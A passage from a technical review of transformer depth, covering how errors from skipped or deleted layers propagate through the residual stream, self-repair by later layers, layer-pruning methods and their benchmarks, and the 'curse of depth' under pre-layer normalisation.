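| Share of layers skipped on the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
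|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

Freezing the prompt at half depth only slightly lowers the model's score on GSM8K but cuts its HotpotQA score by nearly half. This weakens the case for a general boundary at the middle of the stack. It also means that the ten GSM8K problems used by Csordás and colleagues come from a task on which freezing does unusually little harm. One possible reason for the difference is that the model writes out its intermediate steps on GSM8K, and those tokens pass through every layer. In HotpotQA, more of the work of connecting facts may have to happen within the prompt.

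He and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers need to attend to the prompt at all. When the skipped layers computed no keys or values for it, scores fell to 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.2% on HotpotQA. The top third of this model works well enough with prompt representations from a lower layer, but not without any.

Models can learn to do without it, however. Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that layers above the 24th could read only the opening marker and the tokens of the answer. The average score over 11 tests was 51.2, compared with 51.4 for a model fine-tuned normally on the same data. Without the opening marker it was 49.1, so the marker helps, but training probably explains most of the difference from He and colleagues' collapse. (*TokenGate* (2026) uses a more selective version, in which the model learns which prompt tokens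 to keep available to the upper layers.)

When Oh and colleagues lowered the cutoff to layer 16, the average score fell to 45.4, and the losses again varied by task. The score on DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, fell from 51.7 to 35.9, while the score on GSM8K fell only from 67.2 to 62.4. Along with the results for HotpotQA and for Mistral on SQuAD, this suggests that the two-phase account is weakest for questions about a supplied text. The problem isn't universal, though, since freezing did little harm to Llama 2 on SQuAD.

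The upper layers also need to attend to the answer's earlier tokens as the model generates it. In another version with the cutoff at layer 24, Oh and colleagues stopped the answer's tokens from attending to one another above that layer, and the average fell from 51.2 to 47.2. Most of Ben Artzy and Schwartz's tasks have answers of only a few tokens, so their experiments would hardly have detected this dependence.

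## How an early error travels upward

Every intervention described so far puts an error into the residual stream, and the damage depends partly on how the layers above process it. Zou and colleagues suggested that the bottom layers of LLaMA-7B are sensitive partly because their errors spread through the whole stack. But an error could also shrink on its way up, or later layers could partly compensate for it.

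### The error recursion

Run the normal model and the altered model on the same text. If $h_\ell$ is the normal stream at layer $\ell$ and $\tilde{h}_\ell$ is the altered one, the error is $e_\ell = \tilde{h}_\ell - h_\ell$. A layer that hasn't itself been altered now adds $f_\ell(h_\ell + e_\ell)$ where it would normally add $f_\ell(h_\ell)$, so

$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \big[f_\ell(h_\ell + e_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)\big]$$

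This is exact. The stream carries the old error upward unchanged, and the layer adds its response to that error.

If the error is small, the response is nearly $J_\ell e_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ is the layer's Jacobian. This is a matrix of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how much the $i$-th number in the update changes per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the layer's input. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the rule becomes

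$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\, e_\ell$$

An error that enters the stream at layer $s$ therefore reaches the top as

$$e_L \approx (I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{s+1})\, e_{s+1}$$

Interventions on a single layer differ only in the initial error they introduce. Skipping layer $s$ introduces an error of $-f_s(h_s)$, because the layer's whole update is missing. A read substitution, which gives the layer the earlier input $h_{s-k}$, introduces an error of $f_s(h_{s-k}) - f_s(h_s)$, which is usually much smaller in the middle of the stack.

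The rule is exact in the toy model because its layers are linear. In a real layer, a large enough error can move attention from one token to another or switch MLP neurons on and off, and these changes can't be predicted from the slopes at the original state. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured where the approximation fails. They damaged prompts, for example by replacing words, and recorded the resulting change in the state at the last token. They then added a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of that change to the undamaged state and compared the effect on an output score with the first-order prediction.

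The prediction was close at a quarter of the change. At the full change, its error on prompts the model then got wrong was about four times its error on prompts the model still got right in one part of the paper, and about eight times in another. So the rule tends to fail in the cases with the most damage.

Deleting a layer can easily be too large a change for a first-order estimate to predict its effect. Garcia tested a pruning score that uses gradients to make this kind of estimate of each layer's importance. By this score, layers 1 and 2 were the safest pair to delete in Qwen3-8B, but deleting them raised perplexity by 423%. Deleting the best pair found by any method he compared raised it by 3.7%.

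### Why 30 layers can matter more than 5

Each layer normalises its input, so an error's effect depends on its size relative to the residual stream. The stream also grows with depth, so this relative size increases only if the error grows faster than the stream.

As an illustration, with growth rates chosen only for the arithmetic, suppose an error grows 1.1 times per layer and the stream 1.05 times. After $n$ layers, the error's size relative to the stream has changed by a factor of

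$$\left(\frac{1.1}{1.05}\right)^n$$

The error's relative size grows by a factor of about 4 over 30 layers and about 1.26 over 5 layers. If harm is proportional to relative size, the same initial error does roughly three times as much harm near the bottom of the stack as near the top. But this conclusion depends on how fast the error grows compared with the activations. If the error grew only 1.03 times per layer, its relative size would fall to 56% of its initial value after 30 layers, and an early error would do less harm than a late one.

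Mathematicians study this kind of growth in Lyapunov theory, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies to language models. The theory's central quantity, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average logarithm of the growth per step over an indefinitely long run. A transformer has a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so only a finite version of the exponent applies, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

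### Measured Jacobians

Garcia estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the largest possible ratio of $\lVert J_\ell e \rVert$ to $\lVert e \rVert$, using ten prompts per layer. The table gives the averages for some layers of two 24-layer models.

| Layer | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
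| 18 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| 23 | 2.2 | 12.3 |

In both models the first layer can respond very strongly to a small error. This is probably partly because the stream is short there, so an error of a given length is a larger share of it. Higher up, the norms in GPT-2 Medium fall until shortly before the top, while those in Pythia-410M rise steeply in the upper half.

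Garcia reads the low values in GPT-2 Medium as a sign that errors decay there and the high values in Pythia-410M as a sign that they grow. The low values don't establish decay, because his norms appear to describe only the layer's update, and the residual stream also carries the old error upward. A layer with a norm of 0.75 could multiply an error by anything from 0.25, if its response points directly against the error, to 1.75, if it points in the same direction.

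The high values are also only a worst case. If every layer of Pythia-410M from 13 up multiplied an error by as much as its norm allows, the error would grow by a factor of about 250 million. That would happen only if each layer pushed the error into exactly the direction the next layer is most sensitive to. Pythia models still work after a middle layer is deleted, which they couldn't if errors grew anything like that much.

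Two studies suggest that layers don't line up in this way. Farid found that training makes each Pythia layer amplify disturbances more, but also makes the directions that consecutive layers amplify less aligned. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They found roughly chance-level overlap between the directions that one layer amplifies most and those to which the next layer is most sensitive.

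Fernando and Guitchounts measured the whole step $I + J_\ell$, so their results bear directly on whether an error grows. They split each matrix into modes, patterns that a layer only rotates and stretches or shrinks. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, just 17–30% of the modes grow. This fits the tolerance of the middle layers, but it doesn't guarantee that errors shrink there, because the modes aren't at right angles to one another. An error made up of several such modes can grow for a while even if each mode shrinks.

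They also multiplied the matrices for all 32 layers and calculated the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of its output. It was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. A few directions therefore dominate whatever reaches the top, so the direction of an early error matters a great deal. They also conclude that only about seven directions survive, which is too strong because effective rank is relative. If a stack multiplied one direction by 100 and left 99 others unchanged, its effective rank would be about 1.1, although nothing had been lost. The concentration comes mostly from training. In OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 with random weights and about 42 at the end of training.

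### Following one skipped layer through the stack

Csordás and colleagues measured the spread of an error directly. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, then ran it again with layer $s$ skipped at every position and let the change propagate. For each later layer they recorded how much its update changed, relative to its normal size:

$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(\tilde{h}_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert}$$

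The numerator is the layer's response to the error, the bracketed term in the recursion. A value of 0 means that the update stayed the same, and a value of 1 that it changed by as much as its own length, as it would if it vanished. (The published plot stops at 1, so it can't distinguish an update that vanished from one that became several times too large.)

Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack disturbs most of the layers above it, while skipping one in the second half disturbs the later layers much less. Yet the late layers matter about as much for the output probabilities. This is possible because the final state is a sum, so the error at the top equals the missing update plus all the later layers' responses to its absence. If every response is zero, the error is just the missing update. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half do important work mostly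 independently of one another.

Part of the difference may arise because updates in the second half of this model are smaller relative to the residual stream, so skipping one creates a smaller relative error. Later layers might then respond weakly even if they are quite sensitive to one another. To separate the effect of error size from that of sensitivity, one could inject an error of the same relative size at every layer and compare the responses.

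The version that withholds layer $s$'s contribution from only one later layer doesn't propagate the change. To first order, the two versions measure the size of

$$J_\ell\, f_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_\ell\, (I + J_{\ell-1}) \cdots (I + J_{s+1})\, f_s$$

The first is the direct effect of layer $s$ on layer $\ell$. The second also includes everything that the layers between them do differently. For neighbouring layers the two are identical, since there is nothing in between. For distant layers they can differ widely. A large propagated effect with a small direct one would mean that layer $\ell$ doesn't use layer $s$'s output itself but does depend on layers that use it. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the whole stream $h_s$, which would be a far more drastic test. The accompanying text describes removing only the layer's contribution.)

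Both versions report the largest value at any token in any of the ten problems, so a high value for an early layer could reflect either a rare effect or a common one. If skipping an early layer seriously disturbed a later one at only 1% of tokens, the maximum over 1,000 tokens would almost certainly be large, and the plot would look the same as if every token were disturbed. The ratio also becomes large wherever the normal update is tiny. The plots therefore show that skipping an early layer can disturb most later layers, but not how often it does. Reporting the median alongside the maximum would help show how large the effect typically is.

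### Several errors at once

Deleting more than one layer puts several errors into the residual stream, and the damage usually grows faster than the number of deleted layers. In Garcia's tests on GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose by 5.1% with layer 5 deleted, 11.8% with layer 15 deleted as well, and 22.3% with layer 13 also deleted. Deleting layer 13 adds 0.063 to the loss per token in the full model, but 0.090, or 43% more, when layers 5 and 15 are already gone.

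According to Garcia, each deletion slightly changes the states that later layers depend on, which makes further deletions more damaging. The recursion shows one way this can happen. If layer 15 is deleted along with layer 5, the model loses layer 15's update and any correction it would have made to the error from deleting layer 5.

Some of the excess can arise without any interaction between layers, however. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the output scores. Two changes of equal size therefore produce twice the KL of one if they are unrelated, and four times if they are identical. If the extra loss behaves like KL, a correlation of about 0.1 between the effects of the separate deletions would be enough to produce the excess in GPT-2 Medium.

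That explanation works less well for Qwen3-8B, where the cost of deleting consecutive layers jumps.

| Deleted layers | Rise in perplexity | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| 17–18 | 7.3% | 0.07 |
| 17–19 | 11.2% | 0.11 |
| 17–21 | 46.2% | 0.38 |

Layers 20 and 21 together add 0.27 to the loss here, more than twice as much as the other three combined. Neither seems especially important otherwise. Deleting layers 15 and 20 raises perplexity by only 3.7%, and deleting layers 17 and 21 raises it by 6.3%. Perhaps the layers above can handle a state missing three updates but not one missing five, though correlated errors could explain part of the jump.

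### Self-repair

The recursion also allows an error to shrink, which happens when a layer's response $J_\ell e_\ell$ points against the error. Researchers call it self-repair when changes in later layers' output partly compensate for a damaged earlier layer.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how later layers respond when an earlier layer's output changes. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer at the last token with its output on a different prompt, then compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output contributes to the score of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the later layers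 can change in response.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since later layers might also depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In the middle of the stack, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost score. (The paper also gives a figure of 92% for layer 23 of 32. This is the share of variance that the compensation explains, so it describes how predictable the repair is and not how much of the damage it undoes.)

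The recovery had two causes. In some cases, a later attention sublayer contributed more than usual. For instance, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention sublayer 18, sublayer 20 took over part of its role, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less when the attention sublayer no longer raised it.

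The second cause is cancellation by a later layer, which is hardly repair in the ordinary sense. Suppose a sublayer adds 1.0 to a score and a later MLP always cancels 70% of that addition. The sublayer's net contribution is 0.3, so removing it lowers the score by 0.3. Comparing that drop with the direct effect of 1.0 makes it look as if 0.7 was repaired, even though no other component replaced the sublayer's contribution. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation was of this kind.

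It's tempting to attribute self-repair to dropout, but DeepMind trained this model without it, so dropout can't be necessary.

### How reliable the repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller damage on more varied text. They replaced the output of single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, running each model on up to a million tokens of the Pile. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally contributes 0.5 directly to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

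For many heads in the later layers, the layers that followed made up, on average, for part of the loss when the head was removed, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For some tokens they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For others the score fell by more than the head had contributed, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. They conclude that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", holds for individual heads.

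Some of the repair comes from the normalisation just before the output matrix rather than from later layers. A head's output often points partly along the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and the normalisation then scales up what remains by more than before. If the stream becomes 2% shorter, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3, which could offset much of a lost contribution of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as rough, and it is probably too high because they counted negative values as zero. In layer experiments, rescaling also can't restore the original top choice once a different token has moved ahead, because it multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor.

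MLPs that cancel less than usual also contribute to the repair, and a few neurons often account for much of this. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens, so there doesn't seem to be a dedicated repair mechanism.

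These recovery rates may not carry over to deleted layers. Both studies replace a layer's output with one from another prompt, which keeps the stream closer to its usual length than deleting the layer, which sets its output to zero. Rushing and Nanda warn that zeroing an output takes the model especially far from its states during training, and that the repair this seems to trigger may be a side effect of the changed length.

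The evidence is weakest for the earliest layers, whose errors pass through the most subsequent layers. McGrath and colleagues found that replacing an early attention sublayer's output has a large total effect but almost no direct one. Early layers contribute little directly to the final scores, so a measure based on direct effects can't show whether later layers repair damage to early ones.

Garg and Beck's experiment is closer to this case, because a damaged prompt puts an error into the residual stream before the first layer. They trained small attention-only models only on undamaged number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the next number correctly. In the lowest layer, restoring the normal state at a corrupted position changed the output about 20 times as much as restoring it at an intact one. By layers 3 and 4 of 10, restoring it at an intact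 position had the larger effect.

The models may therefore be working around the error rather than removing it. A sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 repeats the same rule, so the intact numbers are often enough to continue it. When a model lacks its first layer, the error affects every token, so the model has no intact positions to use.

Training can make a model much more tolerant of such errors. One of these models originally fell to 50% accuracy when it lost 40% of the numbers. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, it could lose 90% before its accuracy fell that far. Its response to the corruption also became closer to linear, so the first-order rule described it better.

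## Whether the middle layers are redundant

Researchers often call layers redundant when a model still works without them. "Redundant" can mean at least four different things here.

| Claim about a layer | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removable | Delete it | Whether other layers made up for the loss, or an untested task needed it |
| Reorderable | Swap it with another layer | Whether the model could do without it |
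| Replaceable | Overwrite it with a copy of another layer | Whether the model could do without both |
| Useless | No single test | Whether it matters on other text, or when other layers are missing |

Suppose two layers each add the same vector to the residual stream, regardless of their input. Swapping them or replacing one with a copy of the other changes nothing, but deleting either one removes one copy of that vector. Suppose instead that each layer writes the answer "Paris" only if the stream doesn't already contain it. Deleting either layer alone then has no effect, but deleting both loses the answer, so the layers aren't useless even though either one can be removed.

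Even when a layer can be removed with little harm, replacing it with another layer can do more damage. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B adds only about 0.025 to the loss per token. But when Garcia tested replacements between 102 pairs of layers in this model, the lowest KL divergence for any pair was 0.171, for layers 15 and 17. That figure is for the worse of the two directions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that running the wrong layer does more harm than running none. The painters study found the same on a larger scale, when it replaced the middle layers of Llama 2 with copies of the centre layer.

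### Removing up to half of the layers

Most claims of redundancy come from pruning, where researchers delete layers to make a model smaller and faster. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove $n$ layers, they look for the $n$ consecutive layers that together change the direction of the stream least. Their measure is the angular distance

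$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell+n} \rVert}$$

which they calculate at the last token of each text and average over many texts. It is 0 for two states that point the same way and 0.5 for two at right angles. They delete the block with the smallest distance, then "heal" the model by training a small number of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The chosen blocks tend to lie in the upper part of the stack, below the last layer, so these results concern the upper middle more than the exact centre.

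As layers are removed, accuracy on MMLU stays nearly flat and then drops suddenly to chance. The drop comes after about 45–55% of the layers are removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first-generation Qwen models. Retraining the model after removing layers, called healing, delays the drop only slightly, so it isn't the main reason accuracy stays nearly flat at first.

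Without healing, the loss on ordinary text rises to the level of random guessing at about the same point as the MMLU score collapses. With healing, the loss rises slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, with no jump where the MMLU score collapses. Removing layers therefore makes a healed model worse at predicting text even while its MMLU score is flat, and its loss can't be used to predict the collapse.

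Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores similarity and deletes the layers just below the last one. This rule did badly without healing, but with healing it did nearly as well as the similarity rule. Similarity therefore seems to help find layers that can be removed without healing, but it matters much less when the model is healed afterwards.

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" concludes that either current training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge. The differences between model families make a general answer unlikely. If shallow layers held the knowledge needed for MMLU in every model, it would be strange for Qwen to lose it after a fifth of the layers are removed and Llama 2 only after half are.

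Halving the depth of smaller models looks much more harmful when measured by perplexity. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) halved 13 models and then fine-tuned them for 500 steps. Llama-3.1-8B ended with a perplexity of 35.3 on WikiText-2. Garcia measured 8.3 for the intact model on part of the same dataset, and differences in procedure could hardly explain a gap that large.

### Block Influence

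Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, score layers one at a time with a measure called Block Influence:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell+1} \rVert}\right]$$

The score is an average over texts and token positions. A low score means the layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream, and the method deletes the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining. For a single layer, the score gives almost the same information as the angular distance, except that it covers every token. It ignores the length of the residual vectors, which makes sense because the next layer normalises its input.

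A small turn can still matter, though, if a later layer depends on exactly the part of the stream that changed.

Men and colleagues removed ten of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0% to 54.7% according to their main results, or to 52.2% according to their introduction. Its average over eleven tests fell from 58.5 to 53.6, which they report as keeping 92% of the model's performance. This overstates what survives because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. CMNLI, for example, has three possible answers, and both the original and the pruned model score 33.0%, so the score counts as fully retained even though neither model beats guessing. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 62.5%, so the model lost about 60% of its margin over guessing.

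Usama and Jung look for similar layers anywhere in the stack. They group layers whose states resemble one another and keep the layer with the highest Block Influence from each group. In all 13 models, 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-neighbouring pairs as neighbouring pairs have high CKA. They take this as evidence that redundancy isn't confined to neighbouring layers.

But a model has far more non-neighbouring pairs of layers than neighbouring ones. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 neighbouring pairs (96%) are highly similar, compared with 125 of the 351 others (36%). Usama and Jung also treat layers with high CKA as functionally equivalent, although CKA compares the accumulated residual streams rather than what each layer adds. Their pruned models still had lower perplexity than those pruned with ShortGPT in 12 of 13 cases. Spreading the remaining layers across the stack may help even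 if the layers in a group do different things.

### Replacement against interchange

Garcia's *No Free Swap*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, asks whether two tests of equivalence agree on which layers to prune. Let $p$ be the original model's predictions, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the predictions after a copy of layer $j$ overwrites layer $i$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ the predictions after the two layers trade places. With averages over a set of prompts, the two distances are

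$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\big)$$

$$d_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

Replacement distance uses the worse result of the two directions, because layer 5 might replace layer 4 better than layer 4 replaces layer 5. Interchange swaps the two layers with each other, so there is only one result.

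Garcia then used each distance to choose layers to delete. The table shows the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 after deleting three layers, with the deleted layers in brackets. SLEB is an existing pruning method that tries out deletions and measures how much they harm the model. Here, it repeats the measurements after each removal.

| Guide | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2% (15, 17, 20) or 15.3% (17, 21, 26) | 40.3% (24, 25, 26) |
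| Replacement | 48.1% (28, 31, 32) | 39.1% (9, 10, 11) |
| SLEB | 11.2% (17, 18, 19) | 28.3% (10, 11, 25) |
| Random choice | 17.2% (10, 20, 25) | 40.4% (14, 19, 22) |
| Block Influence | 20.3% (7, 11, 17) | 489.5% (2, 3, 5) |

In Qwen3-8B, pruning guided by replacement does nearly five times as much damage as pruning guided by interchange. Garcia estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test text, and the ranges for the two methods don't overlap. However, the 10.2% figure for interchange comes from a version that could delete only layers 15 to 21, which are similar to each other. A version that spread its deletions out did only slightly better than random choice, and replacement did about three times as much damage as that version.

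In Llama-3.1-8B, the two guides do equally well, although they choose different layers. Garcia attributes this to the model's low replacement distances, which are below 0.05 for 27 of its 31 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B none of the 102 tested pairs was even below 0.10. But a tie with each other isn't a success if both also tie with random choice, and SLEB found three layers that cost much less to delete. (With five layers deleted, both guides did beat the random set, at about 85% against 142%.)

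Garcia also counts Mistral 7B as a model where the guides tie. The replacement figures for Mistral repeat the results for the layers chosen by interchange, so they can't show a tie. The evidence that there are two kinds of model therefore comes mainly from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

It's also unclear how much of replacement's failure in Qwen3-8B comes from the distance itself. The pair with the lowest replacement distance was layers 15 and 17, and deleting layer 17 did the least damage of any single deletion in Garcia's tests. But the replacement-guided method deleted layer 32 first. In a smaller check on the same model, Garcia ranked pairs by distance and by the damage from deletion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange. So replacement tracked deletion damage better across the whole stack, even though it chose worse layers.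 The way Garcia turned pair scores into a list of layers may be partly responsible for the failure.

Block Influence's very poor result in Llama-3.1-8B should also be interpreted with caution. Men and colleagues found that the score is high in the early layers of Llama 2 7B, which protects them from selection, but in Garcia's test it selected three early layers. This discrepancy could reflect a difference between the models or between the two implementations.

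Neither distance is likely to predict reliably how much deleting a layer harms the model, because layers may be essential even if they can be swapped harmlessly or have similar effects. For pruning, it seems better to measure the effect of deletions directly. SLEB, which does this, also took about 58% as long as scoring the pairs in Garcia's timing test.

Earlier claims of redundancy need to specify both the test and the model. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of 276 layer pairs have a replacement distance below 0.10, so many of its middle layers can reasonably be described as near substitutes. That description would be wrong for Qwen3-8B, even though several of its middle layers can be deleted with little harm to the model.

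Even layers that can nearly substitute for each other needn't have similar weights. Layers 4 and 5 are the most replaceable pair in GPT-2 Medium, but merging them into one layer with averaged weights raised perplexity by 677%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5%.

### The curse of depth

If so many layers are removable, perhaps training failed to make full use of them. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-layer normalisation. The older alternative, post-layer normalisation, normalises the stream itself after each addition, and not just the copy that a sublayer reads:

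$$h' = \text{Norm}(h + f(h))$$

With pre-layer normalisation, the residual stream grows with depth. Each sublayer divides its input by the input's standard deviation $\sigma$, so a given change to a larger stream changes the normalised input less. The derivative of the update, $J$, therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma$. The derivative of the whole step, $I + J$, approaches the identity matrix $I$, and Sun, Song and colleagues conclude that deep layers barely transform their input.

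That conclusion doesn't follow from the derivative. A layer that adds the same large vector to every state has $J = 0$, but it still changes the output. A derivative near the identity means that a layer's update depends little on small changes to its input. This would make the layer easy to reorder or run in parallel, but it doesn't imply that the layer can be removed.

The argument also depends on updates not growing with the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through a simple case. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect. Trained models do write larger updates in later layers, probably by learning larger scaling factors in the normalisation. But this seems to compensate only partly,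 since Csordás and colleagues found that the size of updates relative to the stream drops near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

To test the account, Sun, Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and measured MMLU. Deleting a layer beyond about the 18th usually lowered the score only slightly. The pattern reversed in BERT-Large, which uses post-layer normalisation. On a reading test, its late layers mattered most and its early ones least. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers also trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. The same reversal appeared between these two models, which is much better evidence than the BERT result that normalisation affects where the dispensable layers are.

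This evidence doesn't show that pre-layer normalisation creates redundancy, because the small model with post-layer normalisation also had dispensable layers, near the bottom. The models are also tiny and were tested on science questions, where they probably score little above chance even with all their layers, so most deletions could not lower the score much.

Their similarity threshold is also generous. They point out that nearly half of Qwen3-8B's layers have an angular distance below 0.2 from the layer before. A distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, and an update at right angles to the stream would have to be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far, so layers well within the threshold could still be changing the stream a great deal.

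### Attempts to make deep layers work harder

Going back to post-layer normalisation isn't an easy fix because it makes deep models hard to train. In one comparison by Men and colleagues, the model that used it diverged after about 26 billion tokens. *Mix-LN* (2024) therefore uses post-layer normalisation in the early layers and pre-layer normalisation in the later ones. This is meant to give the deeper layers larger gradients, the signals used to adjust the model's weights, while keeping training stable.

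Sun, Song and colleagues propose a simpler change called LayerNorm Scaling. It divides the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$, with layers counted from 1, which slows the growth of the residual stream. They report lower loss than with earlier methods in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, though the scaling runs used only 20 billion training tokens.

An independent test by Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, gave less support to LayerNorm Scaling. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. With LayerNorm Scaling, the models' predictions settled earlier in the stack, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. The training set-up might explain the difference. Sun, Song and colleagues warn that the method works less well with a common way of scaling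 down the initial weights, but it's not clear whether that applies here.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs in much deeper models. The standard design with pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. The paper's own design, LayerRoPE, kept improving nearly to 512, though the result at that depth comes from a single run. Extra layers evidently still lower the loss in the standard design well beyond the usual depths, so they are hard to call useless as a group. But they could have lowered it further, since another design reached a lower loss with the same number of layers.

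### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues mainly studied a different way of training, in which a model grows by four layers at a time. Each new block starts as a copy of layers from the middle of the stack, then continues to train. The existing method, MIDAS, copies a fixed block near the middle, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the layers centred on the exact middle.

The table gives results for the 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter models. The "primitives" are small artificial reasoning tasks, such as tracking the values of variables.

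| Model | Loss on held-out text | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter at each layer to read out an early prediction. On a primitive about variables, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also reduced the grown models' performance more. All the models have the same architecture and almost the same loss, so the number of late layers that can be removed depends on training, not just on architecture or loss.

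The grown models also tolerate one kind of reordering better than the standard model does. Swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm in either kind of model. When Kapl and colleagues swapped whole blocks of four layers in the middle, accuracy fell sharply in the standard model but only modestly in the grown ones. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models more than the standard model, especially when those layers spanned two blocks. In the grown models, the order of layers within a block seems to matter more than the order of the blocks.

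So growth made late layers less removable and blocks more reorderable at the same time, which would be contradictory if both tests measured one quantity called redundancy. It also fits the earlier finding that repeating middle blocks helps depth-grown models. (Nobody seems to have run Garcia's replacement test on them. It would be interesting because the blocks began as copies and their weights remain somewhat similar.)

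It is less certain that the extra use of late layers causes the better reasoning. LayerNorm Scaling reduced the use of late layers but raised the score on primitives by nearly ten points, more than MIDAS did. When training ended with mathematical text, LIDAS's lead over the standard model on word problems shrank from about five points to little more than one.

### Letting a model skip its own middle

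If middle layers were unnecessary for most tokens, a model should be able to learn when to skip them. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, built a 12-layer model to test this. In the lower half of the stack, each layer $\ell$ calculates a number $s_\ell \geq 0$ from the state of each token. The model adds these up on the way and uses the total to set a gate:

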